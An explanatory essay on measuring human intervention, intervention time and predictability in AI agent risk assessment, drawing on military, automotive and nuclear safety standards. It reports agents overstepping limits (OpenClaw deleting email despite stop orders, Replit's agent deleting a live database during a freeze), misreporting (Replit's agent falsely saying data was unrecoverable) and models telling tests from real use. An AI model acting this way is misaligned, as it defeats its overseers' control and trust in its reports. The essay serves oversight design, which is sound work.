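# Measuring human intervention, intervention time and predictability in AI risk assessment

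## Why intervention, time and predictability are thought to reduce risk

Safety assessors use human intervention, intervention time and predictability to judge how much risk an artificial intelligence (AI) system carries when it acts on its own. They consider a system less risky if a person can stop it, has time to do so and can foresee what it will do. The same reasoning applies to older machines. A lathe is safer with a stop switch within reach, and a slow leak worries a plant operator less than a burst pipe because it leaves more time to respond.

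Human intervention, intervention time and predictability have become more important because AI systems increasingly work unattended. *When Autonomous AI Tests the Limits of Oversight* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East) quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as saying in 2026, "Having AIs that are more autonomous means less oversight." A chatbot waits for a person after every answer, whereas newer systems can work on a problem for hours or days. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concludes that failures of these systems can do more harm because people have fewer chances to step in.

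### Risk, autonomy and opacity

*Sources of Risk of AI Systems* (Steimers and Schneider, 2022) defines risk as the combination of the probability that harm occurs and the severity of that harm. The definition comes from ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide that underlies standards for machinery and medical devices. Under this definition, a system that misspells one customer's name a day may carry less risk than one that wipes the whole customer list once in ten years.

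An agent is an AI system with tools that let it act, such as running code, sending messages or changing records. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no widely accepted definition. OpenAI emphasises that an agent does tasks independently for its user, while Anthropic emphasises that the language model inside it directs its own steps and tool use. This vagueness causes practical problems, and Lassiter and Bent cite a study by Shome and colleagues in which some users misunderstood when they had to take over from an agent.

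Autonomy is how far a system chooses and carries out actions without a person's involvement. People often confuse it with capability, which is how well the system performs its tasks. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, separates the two by treating autonomy as a design decision. Developers can take one model with one set of tools and give the user any of five roles: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. A very capable agent that must consult its user before each step has low autonomy. A program that can do nothing except call a calculator, but runs all day in the background with nobody supervising it, has high autonomy. For an assessor this means that a high score on a capability test is no evidence that anyone can stop the system, and also that a firm can lower autonomy without waiting for a better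 model. (Steimers and Schneider use the word more strictly, for a system that follows only its own rules and is subject to no outside control. By that standard, they argue, no AI system is autonomous yet.)

A system is opaque if nobody can tell from its design or internal workings why it acts as it does. In conventional software, an engineer can trace a wrong result through the code to its cause. Deep neural networks, the technology behind current language models, store what they have learned in a form that people can rarely trace to a reason. Steimers and Schneider grade transparency in four steps, from systems that come with clear explanations to "black boxes", for which no information about the internal workings is available. Bengio and colleagues report that even the developers of general-purpose AI frequently cannot explain a model's behaviour, anticipate specific failures or show that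 those failures will not occur.

### From a wrong action to harm

There can be a delay between a wrong action and the harm it causes. People can use that time to prevent the harm, but they usually have to complete several steps before it occurs.

Suppose a firm's AI agent maintains its customer database by correcting addresses, removing closed accounts and merging duplicate records. At 2 p.m. one day, it starts merging the records of different people who share a surname and postcode. At 6 p.m., a separate program will email invoices from the same database, and some customers will receive a stranger's bill and purchase history.

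| Step | In the database example | What helps at this step |
|---|---|---|
| Error | 2 p.m.: the agent begins merging the wrong records | Predictability: people who know where the agent fails can keep it off that work |
| Visible sign | 3 p.m.: an hourly count of merged records jumps | Predictability: people know where to put an alarm |
| Notice | An employee sees the count | Predictability: the employee expects trouble there. Time: the sign comes early enough |
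| Decision | The employee works out that the merges are wrong and what to do about them | Time to check |
| Stop | The employee suspends the agent and holds the invoices | Intervention: the controls exist and work. Time: they work before 6 p.m. |
| Harm avoided or not | The invoices stay unsent, or some or all of them go out | Reversibility: people can still repair the records |

Human intervention breaks this sequence by blocking, stopping, correcting or reversing what the system does before the harm is complete. Stopping the system may not be enough. If the employee in the example only switches off the agent, the bad merges remain in the database and the invoice program will still read them at six, so someone must also hold the invoices or restore the records. How hard that is depends on reversibility, meaning whether people can undo an action and how much time, money or effort that takes.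 The firm can restore a merged record from a backup, but it cannot undo the sending of an email that a stranger has already read.

People can break the sequence only if they have enough time. The time available runs from the first sign of a wrong action to the point when people can no longer prevent the harm. In the example, the error came four hours before the invoices, but the time available was three hours because nobody could have reacted before the count jumped. The time needed is how long people take to notice the problem, understand it, decide what to do and act, plus how long the system takes to stop. If the time needed is longer than the time available, the harm happens however well the stop control works.

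Predictability is how well someone can say in advance what the system will do, especially when it will fail. It helps prevent errors, since a firm that knows the agent makes mistakes with shared surnames can give those records to a person. It also helps after an error, because people know where to watch. An alarm on merges of shared surnames might have sounded at 2.05 p.m., which would have added almost an hour to the time available. A predictable system can still perform badly. For example, an agent that mangles every hyphenated surname is highly predictable, and the firm can work around the problem by handling those names itself.

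The likelihood of harm is the chance of a wrong action multiplied by the intervention failure probability, the chance that people do not prevent the harm once the system has gone wrong. If the agent makes a serious merging error in 2 weeks out of 100, and people fail to prevent the harm in one such case out of four, the chance of harm in any week is 0.02 × 0.25, or 0.5%. Better foresight can lower both probabilities. A working stop control and more time lower only the intervention failure probability, but they can also reduce the severity of the harm. For example, an employee who acts at one minute past six may still hold back most of the invoices.

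### Why the three depend on one another

The mathematician Norbert Wiener argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that human slowness can nullify control over a machine. For example, a driver whose brakes work may still hit a wall because there is no time to react and stop the car.

Having plenty of time to intervene doesn't help either if people don't know they need to. Wiener also imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsold bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. The owner could have halted the factory on any day of those six months but didn't know there was a reason to. Wiener compared this to ataxia, in which a patient with sound muscles cannot stand because no signals arrive about the position of the limbs. Foresight, in turn, is of little use without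 time and the ability to intervene. An employee who knows at two o'clock what will happen at six can only wait if they have no permission to suspend the agent or hold the invoices.

An incident from February 2026 shows how these weaknesses can combine. Summer Yue, a director of alignment and safety research at Meta, had connected an agent called OpenClaw to an email inbox and told it to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages in bulk. Krebs on Security (2026) describes screenshots of Yue ordering it to stop by instant message. Yue could not stop it from a phone and had to run to a Mac mini computer. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Yue had first tried the agent on a small "toy" inbox, and that the real inbox was too large for the instructions that had served as guardrails in the trial.

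Yue noticed the error and decided what to do, but the agent did not stop. The confirmation rule and the order to stop both failed. The remaining control was in another place, and the agent kept deleting email while Yue went to reach it. The trial had also given a false idea of how the agent would behave, which is presumably why nobody was at the computer. This is one case, known from Yue's own posts, and the loss was some email. But it shows that a specialist in AI safety could watch an error happen and still lack a working way to stop it.

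### Where the factors come from

Safety engineers had the three factors in their standards before AI agents existed. ISO 12100, the international standard for machinery risk assessment, includes the probability of avoiding or limiting harm as one element of risk. Warren Forensics' *The Concepts of Hazard, Risk, and Harm in Machine Safeguarding* (2022) lists what designers should consider under this part of the standard: whether the people exposed are skilled, how quickly the hazardous situation can lead to harm ("suddenly", "quickly" or "slowly"), how people become aware of the risk, and whether they can avoid the harm. Speed is the time factor, awareness overlaps with predictability, and the ability to avoid harm is close to intervention.

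Engineers also use a risk graph, a kind of decision tree that turns a few judgements about a hazard into the reliability its safety system must have. One judgement is whether people can avoid the hazardous event, which depends partly on who supervises the process, how fast the event develops and how easily people recognise the danger. Engineers choose between two grades, "possible under certain conditions" and "almost impossible". *An Improved Risk Graph Approach for Determination of Safety Integrity Levels (SILs)*, published by the consultancy Primatech, criticises this scheme because people tend to read the grades as extremes with nothing in between. Military and road-vehicle standards have finer categories for much the same judgement.

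This reasoning applies imperfectly to AI, because the person at risk may not be the person who can intervene. A worker near a saw can often avoid harm by stepping back. The customers in the database example cannot do anything about their invoices, so they depend on an employee who may not be looking.

A second line of thought comes from the debate over weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. The British organisation Article 36 coined the phrase "meaningful human control" for what such weapons might lack, according to *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, a paper from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). Roff and Moyes (2016) tried to define what the phrase requires in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing paper for a UN meeting on these weapons. They started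 from the idea that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates they should, without understanding the situation, does not exercise control in any substantive sense. In their account, control requires predictable, reliable and transparent technology, accurate information for the user, timely human action with the possibility of timely intervention, and accountability.

Two of their points apply directly to other systems. First, timely intervention can mean anything from picoseconds to days, depending on the technology and the harm it might do, and they allow another system or process to intervene when events move too fast for people. Second, they treat predictability as depending on both the technology and its setting. A commander is less able to foresee outcomes when a weapon is less predictable, or when it operates in a more complex environment, over a wider area or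 for longer. Similarly, Yue's agent behaved acceptably in the small inbox but not in the large one.

Steimers and Schneider, of the German social accident insurance system's institute for occupational safety, applied the engineering tradition to AI. Their taxonomy lists eight sources of risk, including the degree of automation and control, the complexity of the task and its surroundings, and the degree of transparency and explainability. They keep the possibility of avoiding or limiting damage as a component of the risk estimate. But they warn that putting a human in the loop does not automatically reduce risk and may increase it, because people react slowly or misread the situation. An employee who suspends the database agent halfway through a legitimate repair could leave the records worse than before.

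These sources do not measure how much risk the three factors remove. Steimers and Schneider checked their taxonomy against fatal accidents and found that they had left out hardware faults, but this tested only whether the list was complete. The case for the factors is mostly an argument from the order of events, namely that people can prevent harm if they can foresee it and interrupt it in time. That argument is sound, but it gives an assessor no reason to believe that people can do this with a particular system.

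### Factors that people assume and do not show

Opaque systems make that gap hard to close. A design document may list a stop control, but only a trial can establish whether it halts a particular agent in the middle of a particular task. People who estimate the time available to intervene usually assume that a sign of an error will appear soon after it. When they cannot read a system's reasons, they depend on outward signs, including the system's own reports. Steimers and Schneider point out that a system can give a clear and coherent account of its decisions that is inaccurate or incomplete. If the database agent writes "duplicate merged" in its log after good and bad merges alike, the first real sign may be a complaint from a customer who has opened the wrong invoice, which leaves no time to intervene.

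A long run of good results is evidence of predictability only under the conditions that produced them. Because it looks like proof, predictability is the easiest of the three to take on trust. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so even a test that looks realistic may not reveal how a system will behave in real use.

A mistake about predictability also affects the measurement of intervention and time. Suppose the firm expects its agent to go wrong when deleting accounts. It will set an alarm for deletions, rehearse stopping one, and estimate its intervention time from how quickly a missing account is noticed. All three findings may be correct, but they won't apply if the agent starts merging different people's accounts instead.

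## Sorting a system's actions by how far people can stop them

An assessor lists what the system can do and then classes each action by how far people can stop it. Each action needs its own class because people may have a day to correct one and only seconds to correct another. If a firm classed its whole database agent by the most dangerous action, it would have to test the agent's reports as thoroughly as its deletions. If it chose an intermediate class, it would test the deletions too lightly.

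The list should cover what the agent's permissions allow as well as what its instructions require. For example, if an agent set up to correct addresses has a login that also lets it delete accounts, the list should include deletion, even if nobody plans to ask for it.

Nagy and Sivapragasam (2021), in *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions*, analyzed each function separately in this way for the US Navy. They imagined two robots that carry hazardous packages and counted delivery to the wrong person as a catastrophe. Satellite navigation takes each robot most of the way. A separate function decides when the robot is close to the recipient, and a neural network then takes over the steering and looks for the recipient's profile. Engineers can review the navigation code but not the network, so a single assessment of the whole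 robot would be of little use.

### The database agent and its four actions

The firm's agent is a language model with access to the customer database and to the settings of the servers that run it. It works day and night. Suppose that, after the afternoon of the bad merges, the firm stopped it from merging or correcting records by itself. It now does four things:

- (a) Every night it writes a report on the state of the database, such as the number of duplicates and outdated addresses. An employee reads the report the next morning.
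- (b) It proposes merges and address corrections. A change takes effect only when an employee approves it.
- (c) It reroutes traffic without asking anyone. Traffic here means the requests that the firm's website, call centre and invoice program send to the database, and the agent moves them between servers to balance the load. After a wrong change, requests pile up on a server that cannot handle them. About ten minutes later the server begins to drop them, and the firm loses orders.
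- (d) It permanently deletes the records of closed accounts. A deletion takes a few seconds and covers the backups too, because the firm has promised former customers that it will erase their data.

### The control categories of MIL-STD-882E

The US Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* (2012) sets out how the armed forces and their contractors assess the safety of equipment. For hardware, assessors combine the severity of an accident with its probability. For software, they replace the probability with a software control category, which reflects how much a function does by itself and what safeguards surround it. The standard does this because the likelihood that a single software function will fail is "difficult at best" to determine and cannot be determined from historical data. The same reasoning fits an AI agent in a new job, since nobody has a record of its failures there.

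| Control category | What the software does | Detection and intervention | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, autonomous | Controls hardware that could cause harm | No planned, safe way to detect a fault and intervene before the harm | Too short for intervention; functions are often time-critical |
| 2, semi-autonomous | Controls such hardware, or displays information on which an operator must act at once | Independent safeguards can detect the fault and limit the harm, or the operator takes a planned action | Enough for the independent safeguards; tight for the operator |
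| 3, redundant fault-tolerant | Issues commands that a person or another system must complete, or supplies information for critical decisions | Several independent safeguards cover each hazardous condition | Safeguards can respond within any critical period |
| 4, influential | Supplies safety-related information that an operator uses in decisions | The operator need not act to avoid an accident | No deadline |
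| 5, no safety impact | Neither controls anything hazardous nor supplies safety information | None needed | Irrelevant |

The categories refer to hardware, such as a weapon or an engine. For a database, the assessor can read "hardware" as anything the software could damage.

A function that controls something dangerous belongs in category 1 if no safeguard could detect a fault and act before the harm, and in category 2 if an independent safeguard has time to do so. The safeguard must exist beforehand, so an employee who might improvise a rescue does not count. For category 3, someone or something else must complete the command, and redundant, independent safeguards must also cover each hazardous condition, so a person's approval alone is not enough.

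One sentence under category 2 describes software that displays information on which an operator must act immediately, on the assumption that "the time available does not exceed the time required" for an adequate response. Read literally, this means that the operator has no time to spare and may have too little. This seems to conflict with the rest of category 2, which allows time for intervention, and it may be a drafting error. An assessor who wants category 2 to mean that people can prevent the harm should require the time available to be longer than the time needed.

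Severity has four grades. A catastrophic accident could kill someone or cost $10 million or more. A critical one could cost between $1 million and $10 million, a marginal one between $100,000 and $1 million, and a negligible one less than that. Each grade also has criteria for injuries and environmental damage. Category and severity together give a software criticality index, on which 1 calls for the most thorough work:

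| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Index 5 requires no safety work. At index 4, engineers test the function specifically for safety. At index 3, they test it in depth and also analyse its requirements and architecture. Index 2 adds a design analysis, and index 1 adds a code analysis. A function that could do critical harm therefore needs a code analysis if it belongs in category 1 but not if it belongs in category 2. A function that could do marginal harm needs the same work in either category.

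The index determines how much evidence engineers must gather before they judge the risk, but does not measure the risk itself. According to *MIL-STD-882E*, a conference presentation (Smith, 2012), engineers first identify the hazard, then assign the control category, find the index, carry out the tasks, and use the results to reassess the risk. If engineers do not complete the tasks for index 1, they must record the software's contribution to risk as high. A manager then decides whether to pay for the missing work or seek formal acceptance of the risk.

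Nagy and Sivapragasam think the code analysis for index 1 is probably impossible for a machine-learning function. They advise developers to limit the harm the function can do or give it less control. For catastrophic hazards, they recommend aiming for category 3, which lowers the index to 2. They also want developers to justify any autonomy by documenting whether a person or conventional software could check the AI's decisions.

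The current text of MIL-STD-882E is the version amended on 27 September 2023, according to GlobalSpec's catalogue entry *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023). In the Pentagon presentation *MIL-STD-882E*, DeLuca and Vega (2024) link the amendment to a programme for reducing harm to civilians. They also report that a working group had identified 62 gaps in the standard, and that the Air Force would prepare a successor, MIL-STD-882F, if the Pentagon approved a revision. No MIL-STD-882F appears to have been published by December 2026.

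Unlike a failure rate alone, the control categories separate actions that people can stop from those they cannot. But an assessor can assign the categories from a design document, without knowing how many minutes anyone has to intervene or whether anyone is watching. Van Eikema Hommes (2016), in *Assessment of Safety Standards for Automotive Electronic Control Systems*, a report for the US road-safety agency, warns that semi-autonomous software is not necessarily less risky than fully autonomous software. In aviation, operators of semi-autonomous systems have lost track of which mode the system was in, with hazardous results. Van Eikema Hommes also notes that engineers may find it very hard to verify early in a design that redundant safeguards are independent. The aviation software standard DO-178C avoids these judgements by grading software on severity alone. An assessor who did the same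 for the database agent would give the firm no credit for having an employee on call.

### Controllability in ISO 26262

ISO 26262, the international safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, treats human intervention more quantitatively. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) proposes using it alongside the military standard, which gives little detail on how much mitigation each level of risk needs.

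Controllability in ISO 26262 is the ability of the people involved to avoid a specified harm by reacting in time, possibly with outside help. Those people include the driver, passengers and bystanders. The standard rates controllability from C0 to C3. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) describes C0 as "controllable in general" and C3 as "difficult or impossible to control". *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) describes C1 as "simply controllable" and C2 as "normally controllable".

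Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* quotes the guidance for C2, under which 90% or more of drivers or other road users can usually avoid the harm. The usual figures are 99% or more for C1 and less than 90% for C3, while C0 has no percentage.

These shares can be converted into an intervention failure probability, which is at most 1% for C1, at most 10% for C2 and more than 10% for C3. If the firm's employees fail to prevent the harm from bad merges in one case out of four, merging falls into C3. But C3 also covers actions that nobody ever stops in time. Many of a fast agent's actions would fall into this class, and the scale would not distinguish between them.

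Engineers combine controllability with severity (S0 to S3) and exposure (up to E4), which reflects how often the driving situation arises. The result is an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D. Only the worst combination (S3, E4 and C3) leads to ASIL D, the strictest level, and many of the mildest combinations lead to no ASIL.

A controllability rating can therefore remove a severe hazard from the list of safety problems. Van Eikema Hommes gives the example of a driver who takes a sharply curved motorway exit with adaptive cruise control switched on. The radar cannot follow the curve, so the system may fail to slow the car, and the car could hit the one in front. Severity is S3 and exposure is E2. In its examples, the standard rates the absence of a driver-assistance function at C0 or C1, so this scenario gets no ASIL, whereas a rating of C3 would have given it ASIL B. The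 final level for the hazard may be higher, since engineers must use the worst driving scenario. Van Eikema Hommes could not tell what evidence supported the C0 or C1 rating. Good evidence would require tests with a statistically valid sample of drivers and the real warning display, but engineers usually assign the rating before that display exists.

The scale also suits automated vehicles less well. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* points out that drivers become less available to help as automation increases, which pushes some systems to higher ASILs. According to *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles*, the rating generally rises to C3 in cars that can do all the driving, because the person inside may be unable to control the car. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) calls controllability "potentially problematic" for vehicles without a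 crew.

Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026), in *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, propose rating the car's own fallback instead of the driver's reaction. A fallback might be to pull onto the hard shoulder when the main driving system fails. Their classes run from T0, a seamless handover, to T3, no workable fallback. Anyone who assigns a class must also report the conditions, the number of trials and how confident the success rate is. They then compare the class that the tests support with the class that the designers claimed:

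ΔT = T(achievable) − T(designed)

Suppose designers claim T1 for a car that pulls onto the shoulder, but tests support only T3 on roads where the shoulder is blocked. The gap is 3 − 1 = 2, and the claim is invalid for those roads unless the designers change the car or keep it off them. An assessor could compare the designed and achievable classes of a human stop procedure in the same way.

### Four indicators of timely intervention

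Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, offer a scheme for AI systems of any kind. It has four "timely intervention indicators":

- Time delay is how long the AI's output takes to have a significant effect. An order of magnitude is enough, such as seconds, minutes or hours.
- Observability runs from 0, a complete black box, to 5, a system whose relevant inner workings are trivial to understand.
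- Human attention is how much of the day an operator spends monitoring the system when nothing seems wrong. If nobody monitors it regularly, the assessor records the interval between checks.
- Correctability runs from 0, impossible to correct, to 5, trivial to correct.

Williams and Yampolskiy give a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, a delay of seconds, observability of 3, a check every few weeks and correctability of 5. The owner rarely watches it but can easily reset or replace it. They give HAL-9000, the fictional spaceship computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, a delay of milliseconds, observability of 1 and correctability of 0. The crew also checked HAL only every few weeks, because its makers had guaranteed that it was perfect.

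Two rules follow from the scores. If the delay is very short and either observability or attention is poor, the system needs an oversight component or a monitoring protocol, unless its effects are trivial. If correctability is low and people cannot take the system offline, they need a backup that does not use AI.

The scheme's main advantage over the other two is that it includes human attention, a measure of whether anyone is looking. However, the scores are rough judgements and not always consistent. For example, Williams and Yampolskiy describe the Roomba as "only poorly observable" but still give it 3 out of 5.

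Three features of the scheme could mislead an assessor of the database agent. First, the procedure estimates damage separately for each thing the AI controls but scores the four indicators only once. One set of scores cannot describe both a report and a deletion, so the assessor should score each action separately. Second, observability concerns the system's inner workings, so the agent would score close to 0 for everything it does, even though an employee can see a queue of requests growing without knowing why the agent caused it. Third, correctability depends largely on whether people can turn the AI off or switch to a backup. The firm could easily turn off the agent after a wrong deletion, which suggests a high score, but the records would still be gone, so it is safer to score how easily people can reverse the effect.

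### Classing the agent's actions

The classes below assume a worst likely loss of $200,000 from the report or the proposed changes, $2 million from rerouting and $4 million from deletion. The correctability score in the last column depends on whether people can reverse the effect.

| Action | Control category | Severity | Index | Time delay | Human attention | Correctability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
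| (a) Report | 4 | Marginal | 4 | Hours | Daily | 5 |
| (b) Proposed change | 3 with independent safeguards, otherwise 2 | Marginal | 4, otherwise 3 | Hours | Every proposal | 4 |
| (c) Rerouting | 2 if safeguards work within ten minutes, otherwise 1 | Critical | 2, otherwise 1 | Minutes | Only after an alarm | 4 |
| (d) Deletion | 1 | Critical | 1 | Seconds | Weekly | 0 |

The report belongs in category 4 only while nobody has to act on it to prevent harm. If it were the firm's only warning that a server was about to fail, an employee would have to read it and respond in time, and category 2 would fit better. The category could also change even if the agent stayed the same. Suppose another department connects a program that reads the report every night and closes the accounts it lists as inactive. If the report listed a customer's account by mistake, the program would close it before any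 employee saw the error. The Department of Defense standard calls for reassessing the control categories when older software becomes part of a larger set of connected systems, and the firm should do the same whenever it connects something new to the agent.

The employee's approval completes the command for the proposed changes, but category 3 also requires redundant safeguards. A conventional program could reject any merge in which the dates of birth differ, and a second check could hold back invoices for recently merged customers. Without these safeguards, the only protection is one employee, who may be tired, and category 2 is the more cautious choice.

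Deletion belongs in category 1 because it finishes before anyone could notice a mistake. It would be C3 by analogy with the car standard. Rerouting can't be given a C class until the firm finds out how many of its employees can undo a wrong change within ten minutes.

### When a person is present but cannot act in time

An assessor can easily put rerouting in the wrong category. The design document lists an alarm, an on-call employee and a button that restores the old routes, which suggest category 2. This may be right during the day, when the employee sits next to the console. At 3 a.m., the alarm rings the employee's phone, and the employee has to wake up, log in, work out which of the night's changes caused the queue and reverse it. If that takes fifteen minutes, the firm is already losing orders, and rerouting belongs in category 1 at night. By using an index of 2 instead of 1, the firm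 would have skipped the code analysis for the hours when nobody could step in. Finding the exact shortfall requires calculating the time available and the time needed separately, but the assessor should at least classify each action for the least favourable normal shift, much as car engineers use the worst driving scenario.

Approval can fail in the same way. An employee who receives 600 proposals in a four-hour morning has 24 seconds for each. The records will show that a named person approved every change, but that may not be enough time to discover that two customers with the same surname and postcode are different people. Approval then offers little protection, and the other safeguards have to catch the errors.

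Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter in 2016. It posted within seconds, and users manipulated it into producing hate speech. Williams and Yampolskiy think Tay's operators were probably watching constantly but could not read every message. They argue that a person checking each message before it was posted would have kept the incident from the public. The operators' monitoring was of little use because they saw messages only after publication. A live display of the database agent's deletions would have the same defect. If each deletion instead took effect after a one-day delay, an independent check would have time to stop a mistake, and the action could move to category 2 without a change to the model.

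The military standard also ranks ways of reducing risk. Designers should first try to eliminate the hazard, then change the design, then add engineered safeguards, then install warning devices. Procedures, training, signs and protective equipment come last, and the standard advises against relying on these alone when the harm could be critical or catastrophic. The firm therefore cannot justify category 2 for rerouting by telling the night shift to be vigilant. A separate program that restores the old routes when the queue passes a set length would be a better basis, if a trial confirms that it works within ten minutes.

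## Testing whether a person can intervene

When a control category gives credit for a person being able to intervene, the assessor has to establish that someone can. This requires six conditions. There must be a visible sign that something is wrong, and a person must be paying attention to it. That person must understand enough to choose the right response, have the authority to carry it out, and have a working way to stop the agent. Stopping the agent must also still make a difference, which it would not if the agent had already permanently deleted a record.

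The intervention fails if any of the six conditions fails, so small weaknesses add up. If each condition holds 95% of the time, independently of the others, all six hold about 74% of the time (0.95⁶ ≈ 0.74).

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) gives a shorter list, which *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) summarises. An effective overseer has the means to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a risk, self-control (which fatigue or alcohol can take away) and the motivation to do the job properly. Motivation is easy to overlook. For example, an employee may hesitate to hold invoices again if their manager complained the last time invoices went out late.

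An employee may fail the test for reasons that more training would not fix. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures of human oversight into five groups: the machine, the workflow, the interface, the person and outside pressures. It counts late notification, too little time to react and too little power as workflow failures.

### Choosing the intervention to test

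"The employee can intervene" may mean anything from pressing a pause button to rearranging several programs at once. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, ranks interventions in six levels by the mental effort they take:

| Level | What the person does | Example with the database agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pauses the system or rejects a decision, then lets it resume | Pause rerouting for an hour while a colleague repairs a server |
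| 2 | Takes over detailed control, or changes one decision | Set the routes by hand during the busiest hour |
| 3 | Temporarily changes data, thresholds or rules | Let the agent move less traffic at a time tonight |
| 4 | Changes a rule to find out what happens | Raise the limit and watch whether the queues grow |
| 5 | Changes how the system will behave during some future period | Block rerouting during next week's sale |
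| 6 | Intervenes in several connected processes and allows for side effects | Postpone deletions and reports while holding the routes, because all three use the same servers |

Herrmann derived the levels from a psychological theory of how people plan their actions and did not test them in an experiment. The ranking is still a reason not to generalise from easy cases. An employee who can pause the agent in seconds may need much longer to work out a new threshold, and a trial of the pause button does not show how long that would take.

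Herrmann uses "intervention" only for temporary changes, after which the system resumes by itself. An emergency stop doesn't count, because someone has to restart the system. Restarting may be slow and costly, so people tend to avoid the emergency stop and let a doubtful process run on. Some truck drivers make the opposite mistake. They switch off their automatic brake assistant near motorway entrances, where merging cars can trigger unwanted braking, and then forget to switch it back on. Herrmann recommends a button that suspends the assistant for a set time. A stop control can therefore pass a technical test and still fail in use because employees are reluctant to press it. If the database agent takes two hours to restart, the assessor should find out whether the night shift would stop it if they only suspected a problem.

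### The nuclear regulator's procedure

Nuclear engineers have a tested way of checking such claims. In 1975 a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama damaged the cables of safety equipment and of its backups. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) then required plants to separate the two sets of cables with fire barriers or distance. Some plants instead planned for operators to walk to a valve or switch during a fire and work it by hand. The NRC's *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (NUREG-1852; Kolaczkowski, Forester and colleagues, 2007) gives the criteria for judging such plans. The problem resembles the database firm's, since both involve a proposal to use a person in place of an engineered safeguard.

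NUREG-1852 calls an action feasible if people can complete it in the time available, and reliable if different crews can do so repeatedly, under varying conditions, with a high success rate. A crew that succeeds once in three attempts has shown that the action is feasible but not that it is reliable. Many claims that "a human can always step in" show at most that intervention is feasible.

The regulator's criteria cover most of what the six conditions require:

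| Condition | What NUREG-1852 asks for | What to check for rerouting at 3 a.m. |
|---|---|---|
| Visible sign | Instruments that reveal the need to act, guide the action and confirm that it worked | The alarm rings even if the overloaded server fails |
| Person attending | Enough qualified people on every shift, without competing duties such as firefighting | The on-call employee is not also answering customers' calls |
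| Understanding | Written procedures and regular training | The employee can find the change that caused the queue |
| Authority | Procedures that direct people to the right action, and working communications | The employee may restore the old routes without waking a manager |
| Means of stopping | Undamaged equipment within reach, with keys and tools in known places | The login and the restore button work while the servers are overloaded |
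| Achievable effect | Enough time to diagnose the problem, act and confirm the result | The queue shrinks before the server drops requests |

Under the criterion for instruments, the NRC wants operators to have some independent way of checking the readings. A fire can make instruments give false readings, and one shared fault, such as the loss of a power supply, can distort several readings so that together they look normal. This part of the criterion suits AI agents especially well. The database firm, for example, would have the same problem if its alarm counted only the errors the agent recorded in its own log.

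Plant staff must then demonstrate the action in a drill before relying on it. At least one established crew, selected at random, carries out the whole response with the smallest permitted staff while observers time every step. The drill starts with the first signs in the control room, so the crew has to recognise the problem before solving it.

Several rules stop the plant from making the drill easier than a real fire. Organisers may not choose only the most recently trained crews. Tools stay in their usual places. If a valve wheel is often stiff, the drill must allow for that. When the crew would have to respond to a fault, the planners assume it occurs when it would leave the least time. Since no drill can safely reproduce smoke or fear, the plant must also show that the crew would have more time than it needed in the drill.

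If the crew fails, the plant can shorten the route, move the equipment or add people, and try again. Otherwise it has to give up the manual action and protect the equipment another way. Staff repeat the drill periodically for complex actions, such as those involving ambiguous readings or several people working in sequence. One drill may cover several similar actions if the plant can justify this.

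The database firm could run the same procedure on a test copy of its system. On an ordinary night, at a time the on-call employee doesn't know, an engineer makes the agent send requests to a server that cannot handle them. The agent keeps working during the drill, because a pause command may not cancel instructions it has already sent. The employee passes if they shrink the queue before the server drops requests and the agent does not restore the bad route a few minutes later. If the employee's remote login often fails on the first attempt, nobody fixes it just for the drill.

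One success is weak evidence of reliability. A procedure that fails one time in ten has a 35% chance of passing ten drills in a row (0.9¹⁰), and that chance falls below 5% only after 29 straight passes. Nuclear plants cannot easily stage that many drills, so they rely on spare time instead, but a firm with a good test copy can run dozens.

The analogy is also limited because fires are familiar and plants can list where they might start, whereas an agent may go wrong in a way that nobody has written a procedure for. The firm should therefore hold some drills with faults that the employee has never practised.

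### Instructions and enforced limits

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an AI agent from the coding platform Replit. He had declared a freeze and told the agent repeatedly, in writing, not to change anything without permission. The agent still deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. According to Lemkin's public posts, the agent then reported that it could not restore the data. Lemkin tried the platform's restore function anyway, and it worked.

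The freeze was an instruction, which the language model processed as text with the rest of its input. An instruction only makes a forbidden action less likely. Summer Yue's order that OpenClaw confirm before acting was also an instruction. An enforced limit works outside the model. The database checks which account sent a command and refuses a deletion from any account without permission to delete, regardless of the agent's input or reasoning. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced limits of this kind, including automatic separation of the live and development databases.

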